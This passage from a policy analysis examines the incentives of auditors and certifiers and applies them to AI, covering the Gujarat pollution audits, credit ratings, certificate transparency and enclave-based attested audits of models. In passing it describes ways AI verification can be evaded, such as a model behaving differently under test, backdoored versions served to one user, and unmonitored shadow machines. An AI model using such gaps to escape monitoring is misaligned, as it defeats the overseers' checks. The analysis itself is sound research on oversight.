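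TÜV SÜD had contracts worth €4 million with the mine's owner, Vale, at and around the site. Two other companies had refused to certify the dam, and Vale no longer employed them for the job. The BBC found some evidence that TÜV SÜD's inspectors feared losing its contracts, but could not establish why they signed. The company declined an interview and said it was trying to find out what had happened. If the inspectors signed because they feared losing the contracts, €4 million was important to the people making the decision, even though TÜV SÜD inspects products and buildings all over the world.

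A certifier can have hundreds of clients and still depend on one company that sends them. The pseudonymous *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026) accused the software start-up of that name of faking evidence for its customers' security audits and using auditors who approved it without proper checks. Delve helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, which some assessors now combine with certificates for AI agents. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that Delve denies the claims, saying that independent auditors are responsible for their opinions and that the disputed evidence consists of standard templates. Even if the accusations are false, an auditor that gets most of its work through one such company has reason not to displease it.

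Chip vendors also depend on important customers. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* reports that three direct customers supplied 16, 15 and 13 per cent of the company's revenue in the first half of its 2027 financial year. A customer of that size could ask NVIDIA to delay revoking a flawed generation of chips and threaten to leave if it refused. The threat would be weaker if the customer could not buy comparable chips elsewhere. A government with the legal power to compel a vendor would not need to threaten its sales.

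### Failures that are rare, late or disputed

Buyers in these models always discover a false verdict. If they discover it only with probability *x*, the expected penalty is multiplied by *x*, while the bribe stays the same. In Pollrich and Wagner's worked example, the certifier then needs the following discount factors to stay honest.

| Chance that buyers expose a false verdict | Exact verdicts | Two vague grades |
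|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.976 | 0.968 |
| 5% | 0.988 | 0.984 |
| 1% | 0.998 | 0.997 |

With a 10 per cent chance of exposure, a certifier that gives exact verdicts stays honest only if its owners will accept a return as low as 2.5 per cent per period. Vague grades raise that limit to 3.3 per cent, still less than most businesses expect. Raising the chance of exposure by a third, to about 13 per cent, would help as much without hiding anything from buyers, so the case for vague grades is weaker where detection can be improved.

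An unsafe AI system might never cause a visible disaster. If only one in a hundred did so while its auditor was still in business, the bottom row would apply, and fear of exposure would hardly restrain the auditor. Bad financial advice does harm more often, but a single customer may not notice the harm, so someone would have to compare many customers' results to detect it.

Delay also weakens the penalty. A certifier that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year gives a loss seven years away only about half the weight of an immediate one, and it can keep earning fees in the meantime. At Brumadinho the dam failed quickly, but the legal process has been slow. ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026) reports that the trial of 16 Vale and TÜV Süd employees began in February 2026, seven years after the collapse. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's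 *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* reports that in May, Munich prosecutors expected to finish their investigation around the end of the year or in early 2027. An individual auditor who plans to change jobs in two years may care even less about a distant penalty than the firm does.

Buyers can sometimes see that a certified product is bad without being able to tell whether the certifier was bribed. Suppose an honest certifier gives a single "approved" label to every good product and to one bad product in three. If buyers desert the certifier whenever a labelled product turns out to be bad, even an honest certifier will eventually lose its business, so it has less reason to be honest now. In the worked example, the discount factor needed to sustain honesty rises from 0.8 to about 0.86. If buyers forgive these failures, a bribed certifier can pass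 off its lies as mistakes. Pollrich and Wagner prove that this type of vagueness never makes honesty easier to sustain. Their two grades work because an honest certifier never gives the top one to a bad product.

Most AI approvals are closer to the single label, because even a sound adviser sometimes gives bad advice. When an approved AI fails, the auditor can say that the firm changed the software after the audit, that the firm added instructions the auditor never saw, or that the model behaved differently during the tests. A stored attestation can rule out the first explanation by showing that the approved version produced the answer. It can rule out the second only if the measurement covered the instructions. It can't show whether the auditor missed the fault or saw it and kept quiet.

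A condition in an audit report can protect the auditor in the same way as the one about explosions at the mine. An auditor might approve an adviser on condition that a qualified employee reviews every recommendation, while knowing that the brokerage has thousands of customers and only two such employees. If the advice later caused harm, the auditor could point out that the brokerage had broken the condition, and the approval would not be technically false.

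## Does it help to change who pays the certifier and who chooses it?

A firm that chooses and pays its auditor can reward leniency without offering a bribe. Reformers have proposed taking away one or both of these powers. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on whether this works, from a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat.

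### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, certain heavily polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Taking and analysing all the samples cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

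The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the 473 plants in the experiment to new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

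Under the old rules, auditors reported that nearly 85 per cent of readings met the legal limits, but in back-checks only 56 per cent did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance from 29 per cent of readings to about 5 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms.

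About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues trace this to the penalties. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was just above the limit. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group affect it. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

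The experiment can't show which part of the reform produced the effect, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package and the sample was too small to test the parts separately. The parts also seem to depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. With back-checks alone, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency because it helps them win clients. Random assignment removes that advantage, but an assigned auditor still can't do the work if the fee doesn't cover it.

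Pay for accuracy began a year later than the rest of the reform, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution had been falling at the reformed plants, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started. This comparison isn't randomised, and it assumes that nothing else changed at the same time. The study also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

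### Paying before the verdict

Under a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, and the three main credit rating agencies, issuers would pay for the initial analysis regardless of its result. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, such a fee removes the motive to inflate ratings, even if every investor is naive, because the agency earns nothing extra from a false "good" rating.

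The agreement was weaker than the model's version because it didn't bar agencies from charging again for publication, and the agencies still depended on repeat business. Bolton and colleagues note that a flat fee could also make an agency too cautious if outsiders can't tell afterwards whether it lied. An auditor paid this way might reject a sound AI system because nobody would blame it for a rejection.

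Paying an auditor upfront also weakens its motive to examine carefully. Suppose an auditor receives 100 in advance to examine an AI adviser. A careful examination costs the auditor 60 and gives the right verdict 95 per cent of the time, while a quick one costs 10 and is right 70 per cent of the time. The auditor keeps 40 if it is careful and 90 if it is quick. If nobody can see how hard it worked, it has a reason to do the quick examination and honestly report what it finds. In Bolton and colleagues' extreme case, the rating agency does no useful analysis, issuers expect this, and nobody hires it, though even that could be better than an agency that rates everything as good.

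Someone could restore the auditor's motive to work carefully by repeating one audit in five and withholding a payment if the verdicts disagreed. If the repeat is always right, careful work lowers the auditor's chance of losing the payment by 5 percentage points (0.2 × 0.25). The payment would have to be at least 1,000, ten times the original fee, to justify spending the extra 50 on careful work. Repeating every audit would lower that minimum to 200.

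Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013) similarly conclude in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* that when nobody can see an agency's effort, its pay should depend on both its rating and how the investment turns out. But in their model, the strongest reward for a careful first rating is to pay only if that rating proves right, which leaves the agency little reason to work on a revision after a mistake. Even the best compromise makes the agency slow to admit errors. An AI auditor paid on similar terms might be slow to withdraw approval from a fingerprint it should never have approved.

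Upfront fees do less harm if accuracy depends on work the auditor did before anyone hired it. An auditor that has already built a good set of automated tests may run them properly for a flat fee, but one that has to spend weeks looking for hidden behaviour is more tempted to stop early. A later version of the paper by Bolton and colleagues recommends combining upfront fees and compulsory publication with oversight of rating methods.

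Changing when fees are paid would do little for many reference values, because a developer that approves its own fingerprints pays nobody and a chip vendor earns its money from selling chips.

### Publishing every verdict

A firm that pays every auditor in advance can still hide the verdicts it dislikes. Bolton and colleagues therefore add compulsory publication to the Cuomo plan. In their model, publication protects naive investors from ratings shopping, but it also reduces the number of ratings. An issuer no longer gains from a second opinion it can't hide, so it buys only one. A government that wanted several opinions on an AI system would have to require them.

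Disclosing that an audit took place may be enough. In *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015) study investors who understand the issuer's incentives but don't know how many agencies it approached. One published rating could mean that the issuer asked only one agency or that it hid a worse rating from another. Investors allow for this on average but can't tell which happened in a particular case, so some bad projects get funded. If investors knew every agency the issuer had approached, they would assume the worst about any missing rating, and issuers would choose to publish every rating. By contrast, upfront fees make shopping for ratings more expensive without eliminating it.

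This supports making AI developers register each audit before it begins. A disclosure rule for reference values would cover every version of a pipeline that an auditor examined, including those it rejected. Otherwise a firm could submit ten slightly different versions and show customers only the one that happened to pass.

Certifiers are unlikely to adopt such a rule voluntarily. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, rating agencies profit from secrecy because issuers buy more ratings when they can hide the bad ones. In 2009, the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed compulsory disclosure of preliminary ratings but didn't adopt it. The rule would also be difficult to enforce, since a developer could describe a trial audit as an informal conversation or run the auditor's tests itself beforehand.

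### Charging the people who rely on the verdict

Rating agencies originally charged investors, and most switched to charging issuers in the 1970s, though at different times. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh cite a study by Jiang, Stanford and Xie, which found that Moody's gave systematically higher ratings than Standard & Poor's (S&P) from 1971 to mid-1974, when Moody's charged issuers and S&P charged investors. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings essentially matched Moody's. Something else may have changed at S&P at the same time, but the pattern is what one would expect if being paid by issuers made agencies more lenient.

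In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model, ratings are more accurate when investors order them, but investors order them even when the information isn't worth its cost. Which arrangement is better overall depends on what everyone believed about the investment beforehand.

*Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) assumes that the certifier is always honest and finds that buyers learn more when sellers pay. Sellers use certification to signal that their product is good. If every firm with a good product gets a certificate, buyers can infer that a product without one is worse, even though nobody has examined it. A buyer who pays for certification is using it to inspect the product, and she learns something only if the inspection takes place.

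Suppose 30 of 100 AI advisers are good and the rest are mediocre. A good adviser is worth 3 to a buyer and costs 1.8 to provide, while a mediocre one is worth 1 and costs nothing. Certification costs the certifier nothing. If sellers pay, the certifier charges 1.2, which takes the whole profit on a good adviser. All 30 good advisers get certificates and sell for 3, the others sell for 1, and every buyer knows whether her adviser is good.

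If buyers pay for inspections, a seller's asking price becomes a claim about quality. Some sellers of mediocre advisers ask the same price as sellers of good ones and hope the buyer won't pay to inspect. If buyers always inspected, nobody would bluff this way and inspections would be pointless, but if they never inspected, every seller of a mediocre adviser would bluff. The market therefore settles where only some of these sellers bluff and only some buyers inspect.

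The certifier's fee determines how much advisers bluff. A low fee discourages bluffing, but then buyers are fairly sure of what they are getting and won't pay much to check. The certifier earns the most by charging 0.5. At that fee, 30 mediocre advisers charge 2, the same price as the 30 good ones, so a buyer who sees that price has an even chance of getting either. An inspection is worth most to her then because she is as uncertain as she can be.

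| Per 100 advisers | Sellers pay 1.2 | Buyers pay 0.5 | Buyers pay 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre advisers priced as good | 0 | 30 | About 2 |
| Inspections | 30 | 30 | About 21 |
| Certifier's income | 36 | 15 | About 2 |
| Sales lost because an inspection exposed a bluff | 0 | 15 | About 1 |

With a subsidy, charging buyers can produce more total value than charging sellers. If each inspection costs the certifier 0.1, this happens once the fee buyers pay falls below about 0.087. Cheap inspections deter most bluffing, and buyers don't have to inspect every good adviser. Stahl and Strausz see this as a justification for subsidised consumer organisations that sell their test results to the public.

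The model leaves out bribery and pressure, which are the main reasons for wanting buyers to pay. Stahl and Strausz conclude that switching to buyer payment makes sense only if these problems are considerably worse when sellers pay. They also note that a seller with a bad product would want to bribe the certifier no matter who pays the official fee.

Buyers have trouble sharing the cost. Bolton and colleagues mention that rating agencies stopped charging investors at about the time photocopiers spread, because investors could pass reports to people who hadn't paid. An approved fingerprint is even easier to copy. Once one customer of the brokerage had paid to learn that a fingerprint was sound, she could post it online and everyone else could check their own attestations against it. Bolton and colleagues suggest a tax on transactions to fund ratings. A similar tax here would make everyone contribute,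 but a government would then have to set the certifier's pay and monitor its work.

Independent funding can also let a tester avoid asking the firm for anything. Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer organisation with state support, used to order products from their makers, but began buying them in shops after finding that makers had tampered with the test items. A subsidised tester could likewise test an AI adviser through ordinary customer accounts. It wouldn't see the model's internals, but the brokerage would have no obvious way to give it specially prepared answers.

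### Assigning auditors to AI companies

When an outside body assigns auditors and fixes their pay, a client can't dismiss an auditor for an unfavourable report. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly, so there is little experience with other arrangements outside their experiment.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which also proposed the four AI Assurance Levels, lists several ways to pay auditors of leading AI developers. A regulator could run a central pool, or the industry could pay a levy to an independent body. Insurers or companies that use AI in high-stakes work could also pay. The paper argues that these arrangements could make auditors more independent, but it doesn't recommend any of them because there is so little evidence.

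It considers insurers promising because they need accurate estimates of risk. But an insurer is only concerned with losses it covers. If the brokerage's adviser steered customers into expensive funds and no customer sued, the brokerage's insurer would lose nothing. A pool also needs someone to run it. If an industry body ran it, developers might collectively choose lenient auditors through that body. A government eager for its own AI companies to succeed might also choose lenient auditors.

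Frontier AI lacks several of the conditions that helped in Gujarat. More than 30 audit firms took part in each year of the experiment, and they did broadly the same work. Brundage and colleagues put the specialised workforce for assessing frontier AI at only a few hundred people, in organisations that often concentrate on one danger, such as deception or biological weapons, so random assignment could send a biologist to test for deception. With so few developers, an auditor would also expect to work for the same client again. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit AI, but they would also give auditors more time to become friendly with the client.

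An assigned auditor would also need a legal right to examine the system, since a developer that disliked its auditor could otherwise provide less access. Even in Gujarat, where a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure, about 30 per cent of the plants in the study submitted none in a given year.

The back-check is the hardest part to copy. An engineering college could take another sample at the same chimney and compare the numbers, but there is no standard instrument for measuring whether a model would deceive its developer. If the second examiner in the earlier example were right only 80 per cent of the time, and its mistakes were unrelated to the auditor's, the payment at stake would have to rise from 1,000 to about 1,670. Even a careful auditor would then lose the payment in 23 per cent of the repeated audits, which is hard to defend as a penalty for carelessness.

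Ordinary AI advisers are closer to the Gujarat plants. Hundreds of brokerages could be using them, and the question is narrower. A back-checker could send each adviser the same invented customers and count how often it recommended an unsuitable high-commission fund. The back-checker could also test the exact version the auditor had approved, whereas a plant's emissions may have changed before the second visit. People would still have to agree on which funds suit which customers, and someone would have to penalise the worst advisers. Without penalties, we have little reason to expect the firms to improve as the dirtiest plants did.

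Assigning a new auditor to every reference value would be impractical if a firm updated its software each week. A public body could instead assign one auditor to approve all of a firm's versions for a fixed period, while a second auditor repeats some of the approvals. If the build is reproducible, the second auditor can confirm objectively and with little work that the listed fingerprint belongs to the approved source code. This check would not show whether the first auditor was right to approve the code.

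## Can public logs, attested audits and several trust roots limit what one root can do?

Readers still have to take an auditor's word, even when the auditor is well paid and randomly assigned. Engineers have tried to reduce this dependence by putting a trust root's decisions on public record, running audits inside protected hardware, and requiring several roots to agree. Most of the experience with these methods comes from the web.

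### Three certificate authorities

When a browser opens a bank's website, it checks a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site's key belongs to the bank. Most authorities charge the sites they certify, and they hire their own auditors. A browser accepts dozens of authorities, and normally any of them can vouch for any site, so one careless authority endangers every site.

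In the summer of 2011 an intruder took over the servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* dates the first traces to 17 June and counts 531 false certificates for 344 domain names. DigiNotar found 128 of them in a routine check on 19 July and revoked them, according to the *Interim Report* by Fox-IT, the security company that investigated. Another firm regularly tested and audited DigiNotar. In its report of 27 July, which Fox-IT later read, this firm concluded that the intruder had gained administrator rights on servers that issued certificates, but the public heard nothing about it.

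DigiNotar had missed a certificate that let its holder impersonate Google. Someone used it against Gmail users in Iran from 4 August until DigiNotar revoked it on 29 August. Requests to check the certificate came from about 300,000 internet addresses in that time, and SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors security threats, reports that over 99 per cent of them were Iranian. The attack came to light when Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google's sites, warned a user in Iran. Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers* recounts that browser makers then rushed to withdraw their trust in DigiNotar. The Dutch government did the same, and DigiNotar was bankrupt before the end of September, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*.

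The intrusion left parts of DigiNotar's records missing, so even DigiNotar didn't know which certificates existed. Google engineers proposed a remedy called Certificate Transparency, in which authorities enter their certificates in public logs. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, a promise to publish the certificate within a set time, usually a day. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected newly issued certificates without such timestamps.

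The operator of a public log can add to it but can't secretly rewrite it. The operator hashes every certificate, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single top hash remains. Anyone who has kept an earlier top hash can demand proof that the new log contains everything in the old one. Proving that a particular certificate is in a log of a billion takes about 30 hashes, one for each level, or less than a kilobyte. A dishonest operator could still show one log to a victim and a different one to everybody else, so observers have to compare the top hashes they receive.

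A log lets the owner of a domain name find a false certificate, though it doesn't stop an authority from issuing one. In 2015 Google discovered through the logs that a subsidiary of Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer searched the logs and found more than 100 other improper certificates from Symantec's authorities. Google decided that year to phase out trust in those authorities, and Symantec sold the business to a competitor. Chrome stopped accepting the last of the old certificates in October 2018, 21 months after Ayer's report. The long transition gave thousands of site owners who had done nothing wrong time to replace their certificates.

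Google decided that Chrome would stop trusting Entrust certificates, although there was no known attack on users. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) traces the company's disputes with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and with other companies back to 2020. Google cited six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve (quoted in Sectigo, *Google to distrust Entrust SSL/TLS certificates*). Entrust's chief executive told customers that the events had no security implications, according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. Google announced the decision on 27 June 2024 and, after one postponement, scheduled blocking to begin on 12 November (Google, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, 2024).

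When Chrome stopped accepting new Entrust certificates, it continued to accept older ones until they expired, and used the timestamps in public logs to tell old from new. Without those timestamps, Entrust could have backdated new certificates. Site owners could move to one of the many other authorities Chrome accepted, so the punishment fell mainly on Entrust.

Browser makers could enforce these decisions because their software runs on the receiver's computer and can reject a certificate without the site's consent. They don't depend on authorities for income, and a site that visitors can't open has to find another authority quickly. Browser makers do have interests of their own, since Google now runs an authority, but anyone can look up most of the evidence they rely on, whereas DigiNotar's auditor had reported to DigiNotar.

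### Logs and rebuilds for AI software

A developer can log approved software in the same way. It publishes the fingerprint of each release, and customers' software refuses to connect to any machine running software whose fingerprint isn't in the log. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that this makes it harder to prepare a backdoored version for one user, because that version would have to appear in the public log. If the brokerage added an unexamined version to its approved list overnight, the auditor could see the entry in the morning.

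Google could tell immediately that the certificate for google.com was false because it knew what it had requested. An auditor can likewise recognise a fingerprint that someone listed under its name without its approval. But a log doesn't show whether an auditor examined the right pipeline carelessly or passed it to please a client.

Reproducible builds let outsiders connect a logged fingerprint to source code they can read. The developer has to keep every build input the same, including the compiler, libraries and settings. According to Trask and colleagues, one honest person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. The method cannot detect a backdoor inserted by the compiler itself, because everyone who uses that compiler will get the same compromised file.

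Commercial AI services have not reached this standard. *OpenPcc* (2026), which compares designs for private AI services, finds that Apple logs the software images its servers run but publishes only part of what an outsider would need to rebuild them, and that Google and Anthropic publish neither the source code nor the finished software for their designs. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google does publish the firmware of its protected cloud machines as a signed file, but not the source code. An expert can take the file apart but can't check it against the code Google says it used.

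A model's weights are even harder to rebuild, because nobody can repeat a large training run cheaply or expect to get identical numbers. For the weights, a log can show only whether the developer has replaced them.

Logs also record only what someone submits. Gloria Z points out that an operator could run a second protected machine beside the one it reports, with a different model and no monitoring, and the first machine's attestation wouldn't reveal it. The brokerage's customer is safe from this if her software requires an attestation for every answer, but that check doesn't protect a government trying to limit the training of dangerous models. Gloria Z calculates that 1 per cent of a 10,000-GPU data centre could reach one proposed treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about 100 days.

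### Audits inside an enclave

A developer could still misreport an audit's result, or show the auditor one model and customers another. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, try to prevent both by running the audit in an enclave.

An enclave can first compress the developer's model to fit the hardware and sign a statement linking the fingerprints of the original and compressed versions. For the audit, the developer sends the encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. The enclave runs the test and signs the result together with the fingerprints of the model, program and questions. This signed record goes into a public log. When a customer later uses the service, another enclave compares the model's fingerprint with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Every answer comes with an attestation linking it to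 the audited model and its score.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. A compressed version in the enclave answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. The two produced toxic text at about the same rate (2.4 and 2.6 per cent). The enclave version generated under two word fragments a second instead of 202, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 fragments instead of $0.12, or 48 times as much, mainly because these enclaves have no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with protected GPUs to cost as little as five times as much as ordinary use.

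The accuracy gap also limits what the audit proves, because the protocol lets a developer serve the full model based on an audit of the compressed one. The log can prove that the compressed model was made from the full one, but the two don't behave identically, so a safety test of the compressed model may not hold for the full one.

*Attestable Audit*, by Imamura, describes how a customer can verify that a running program passed certain automatic checks without seeing its source code. One enclave builds the developer's program and signs a statement that source code with a certain fingerprint produces a file with a certain measurement. Another enclave runs the checks on the same source code and signs the results. The developer installs the program and sends both certificates to the customer's verifier, which already has the measurements of the two enclaves because their software is public.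 The verifier confirms that the machine it is connected to has the measurement in the build certificate, and that both certificates refer to the same source code and build settings.

Imamura's prototype covers only the audit certificate. It takes a Python program, checks its syntax, scans it for common security mistakes with a tool called Bandit, and signs the findings together with the program's fingerprint. The same scheme could certify a model's score on a test, but the prototype does not attempt this.

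Trask and colleagues wanted to keep the test questions secret from the developer as well, since the developer could otherwise train on them. One party rents an enclave, and both check its software. If their programs have to fit together closely, they can first exchange mock versions. They then upload the real model and test, along with the code to run them. Each may black out confidential parts of its code, provided a tool confirms that those parts use only permitted functions that can't send data out. When both have approved the code, the enclave runs it and releases the results to whichever party they agreed on.

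The pilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons and self-harm. A second test, with Singapore's AI safety institute, concerned harmful content in that country. The paper demonstrates the procedure but reports no scores. Legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing power. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite in a form the tool could check, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which ran the evaluation, accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI had to trust the company whose model it was testing.

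| Design | What it prevents | What people still decide | Whose hardware or checks the reader must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Altering a result, or serving a different model under the audited one's score | The tests, the pass mark, and whether the compressed model is close enough | Amazon, as hardware vendor, host and signer |
| Imamura | Attaching a verdict to other source code, or running a program built from other code | The checks, their settings, and which certificates to show | The vendors of the enclaves, and a neutral host |
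| Trask and colleagues | Training on the questions, if the checks on the code hold | The questions, how to grade the answers, and what to publish | Intel and NVIDIA for the chips, and Google as host and verifier |

Suppose an auditor gives the brokerage's adviser 1,000 invented customers and the adviser recommends suitable funds to 730. An enclave can prove that the score was 730, but someone has to decide how hard the cases should be and whether 730 is enough. If the cases are secret, outsiders can't tell whether they were easy. An auditor who wants to please a client can therefore choose an easier test instead of falsifying the score.

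The developer can also run many tests and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a leading developer tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before publishing the best one's score. Attested audits would not prevent this, because all 27 scores would be genuine. Imamura acknowledges the problem and advises readers to specify in advance which checks they require. A log would help too, but only if the enclave recorded the start of each test. If it recorded only finished results, whoever controlled the machine could keep a bad result out of the log by switching the machine off or blocking the result before it got there.

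### The data-centre operator as another root

An attestation from an Intel processor normally doesn't reveal where the machine is, so someone who extracts a signing key from a server at home can forge a report that looks like one from a guarded data centre. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, describe a remedy in which a separate signed statement links the identity number already in each machine's evidence to a named owner. The customer's verifier checks that the number in the statement matches the one in the evidence. Intel defines the statement's format, but the operator or another party responsible for its machines signs it.

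A home attacker now needs a machine on a respected operator's list as well as a stolen key. The operator gains little new power to cheat, since it could already attack its own machines physically. But the endorsement shows only who owns the machine, not how well they guard it. If the brokerage owned the server, it could truthfully sign for it, and the customer would at least learn that the company she distrusted had physical control.

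Bronk and colleagues let each verifier's owner decide which owners to accept. They also recommend short validity periods for endorsements, because the format has no built-in way to announce that an operator has withdrawn one. But Intel's tool sets the period to five years by default. If an operator sold an old server without resetting its identity, the buyer's machine could still appear to be in the operator's data centre.

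The scheme has shipped only in part. The specification was still a draft in July 2026. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by the moderator Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, announced the first version of a tool that extracts the identity numbers, but did not list signing endorsements among the tool's features. The release notes for Intel's Windows attestation software of 13 August (Intel, 2026) don't mention the scheme. No operator is publicly known to be issuing these endorsements.

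Google already offers a simpler check for its own cloud. It publishes a registry of its machines, and a customer's software can look up the identity number in an attestation to see whether the machine belongs to Google. Flashbots, a company that builds infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain, has added the lookup to its verification software, but it would prefer Intel's scheme because any hosting company could use it. Researchers have also proposed ways to establish a machine's location without Intel's new format. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes a protocol meant to catch an attacker who passes off one machine's evidence as another's.

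### When more roots help

Suppose there are three trust roots, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being dishonest. The protection they give depends on how the reader combines them.

| Arrangement | A false pass requires | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three must confirm the same fact | Three dishonest roots | 0.05³ = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000 |
| Any two of the three must confirm it | At least two dishonest roots | 0.00725, or 1 in 138 |
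| Each vouches for a different link | At least one dishonest root | 1 − 0.95³ = 0.143, or 1 in 7 |
| All three check the same fact, but the sender chooses which verdict to show | At least one dishonest root | 0.143, or 1 in 7 |

If a single root gives a false pass 5 per cent of the time, adding two more makes a false pass 400 times less likely when all three confirm the same fact, but almost three times more likely when they are links in a chain. The earlier receiver, who thought a pipeline 30 per cent likely to be sound and needed 80 per cent before relying on it, needs a credibility of at least 89 per cent. Three confirmations of the same fact offer more than 99.9 per cent, while a chain of three links offers about 86 per cent, which is too low for her to rely on the pipeline.

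Most attestations are chains that depend on each link. In 2026 Apple began to run part of Private Cloud Compute, its private AI service, in Google's data centres. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes three stacked layers of hardware trust. NVIDIA's technology protects the GPU, Intel's protects the main processor, and Google's Titan chip helps verify that the machine started correctly. These jobs are largely different, so using three vendors gives less protection than having all three check the same thing. The arrangement does have one advantage over Apple's original design. *OpenPcc* objects that Apple both ran that service and made the hardware that attested to it.

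Adding a second root to each link can strengthen a chain. If both roots must agree, the chance of a false pass over three links falls from 14.3 per cent to about 0.75 per cent. This takes six parties instead of three and makes the service less reliable. If each of three honest roots is offline or wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the time, a reader who requires all three will reject a sound answer 14.3 per cent of the time.

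Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several vendors' hardware and letting each reader decide which attestations to trust. This protects readers only if they make that choice themselves, because a developer that can send just one attestation will send the one from a compromised machine. Either way, using more machines makes a leak more likely, because each holds a copy of the model and the test questions. If three machines each have an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 14.3 per cent.

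The roots may also fail together. The physical attacks of 2025 affected both Intel and AMD, so confirmation from each would have given little protection against someone able to carry them out. The chip vendors and largest cloud companies are mostly American and subject to the same government's orders. In August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed a serious flaw in its software library for checking attestations, so two verifiers using it could have made the same mistake. Auditors may depend on the same client or read the same misleading documents from it.

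Even a small shared risk outweighs the benefit of adding more roots. Suppose an event that compromises all three roots at once has a 1 per cent chance of happening, and the roots are otherwise independent as before. The chance of a false pass rises from 0.0125 per cent to just over 1 per cent, about 80 times higher. Adding more roots exposed to the same event can't bring it below 1 per cent. Adding one root in another country, with different hardware and customers, would help a reader more than adding several that resemble the existing ones.

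### Who would punish an AI trust root?

Trask and colleagues hope that attestation will eventually be as easy to use as the padlock icon that browsers show for secure websites. The padlock was useful because a browser maker could stop accepting certificates from DigiNotar, Symantec or Entrust. The brokerage's customer reads its adviser's answers in an app that the brokerage probably wrote. If an attestation failed or the log showed an unexamined fingerprint, the brokerage would decide whether to warn her.

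Apple's devices come closest to filling the browser's role. They check that a server is running publicly logged software before they send it a private request. When Apple owned the servers, it was enforcing rules against itself. With Google as host, Apple's devices can refuse another company's machines. Apple still writes the software and decides what goes into the log, so its users have no comparable protection from Apple.

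Large customers could take on the role for the services they buy. A bank could run its own verifier and reject every pipeline approved by an auditor that had misbehaved. A financial regulator could require brokerages to let an independent app check their attestations, or could watch the logs itself and fine offenders. The customer or regulator has to be willing to act before there is a scandal, as Google did with Entrust. Most individual customers have neither the time nor the influence to do this.

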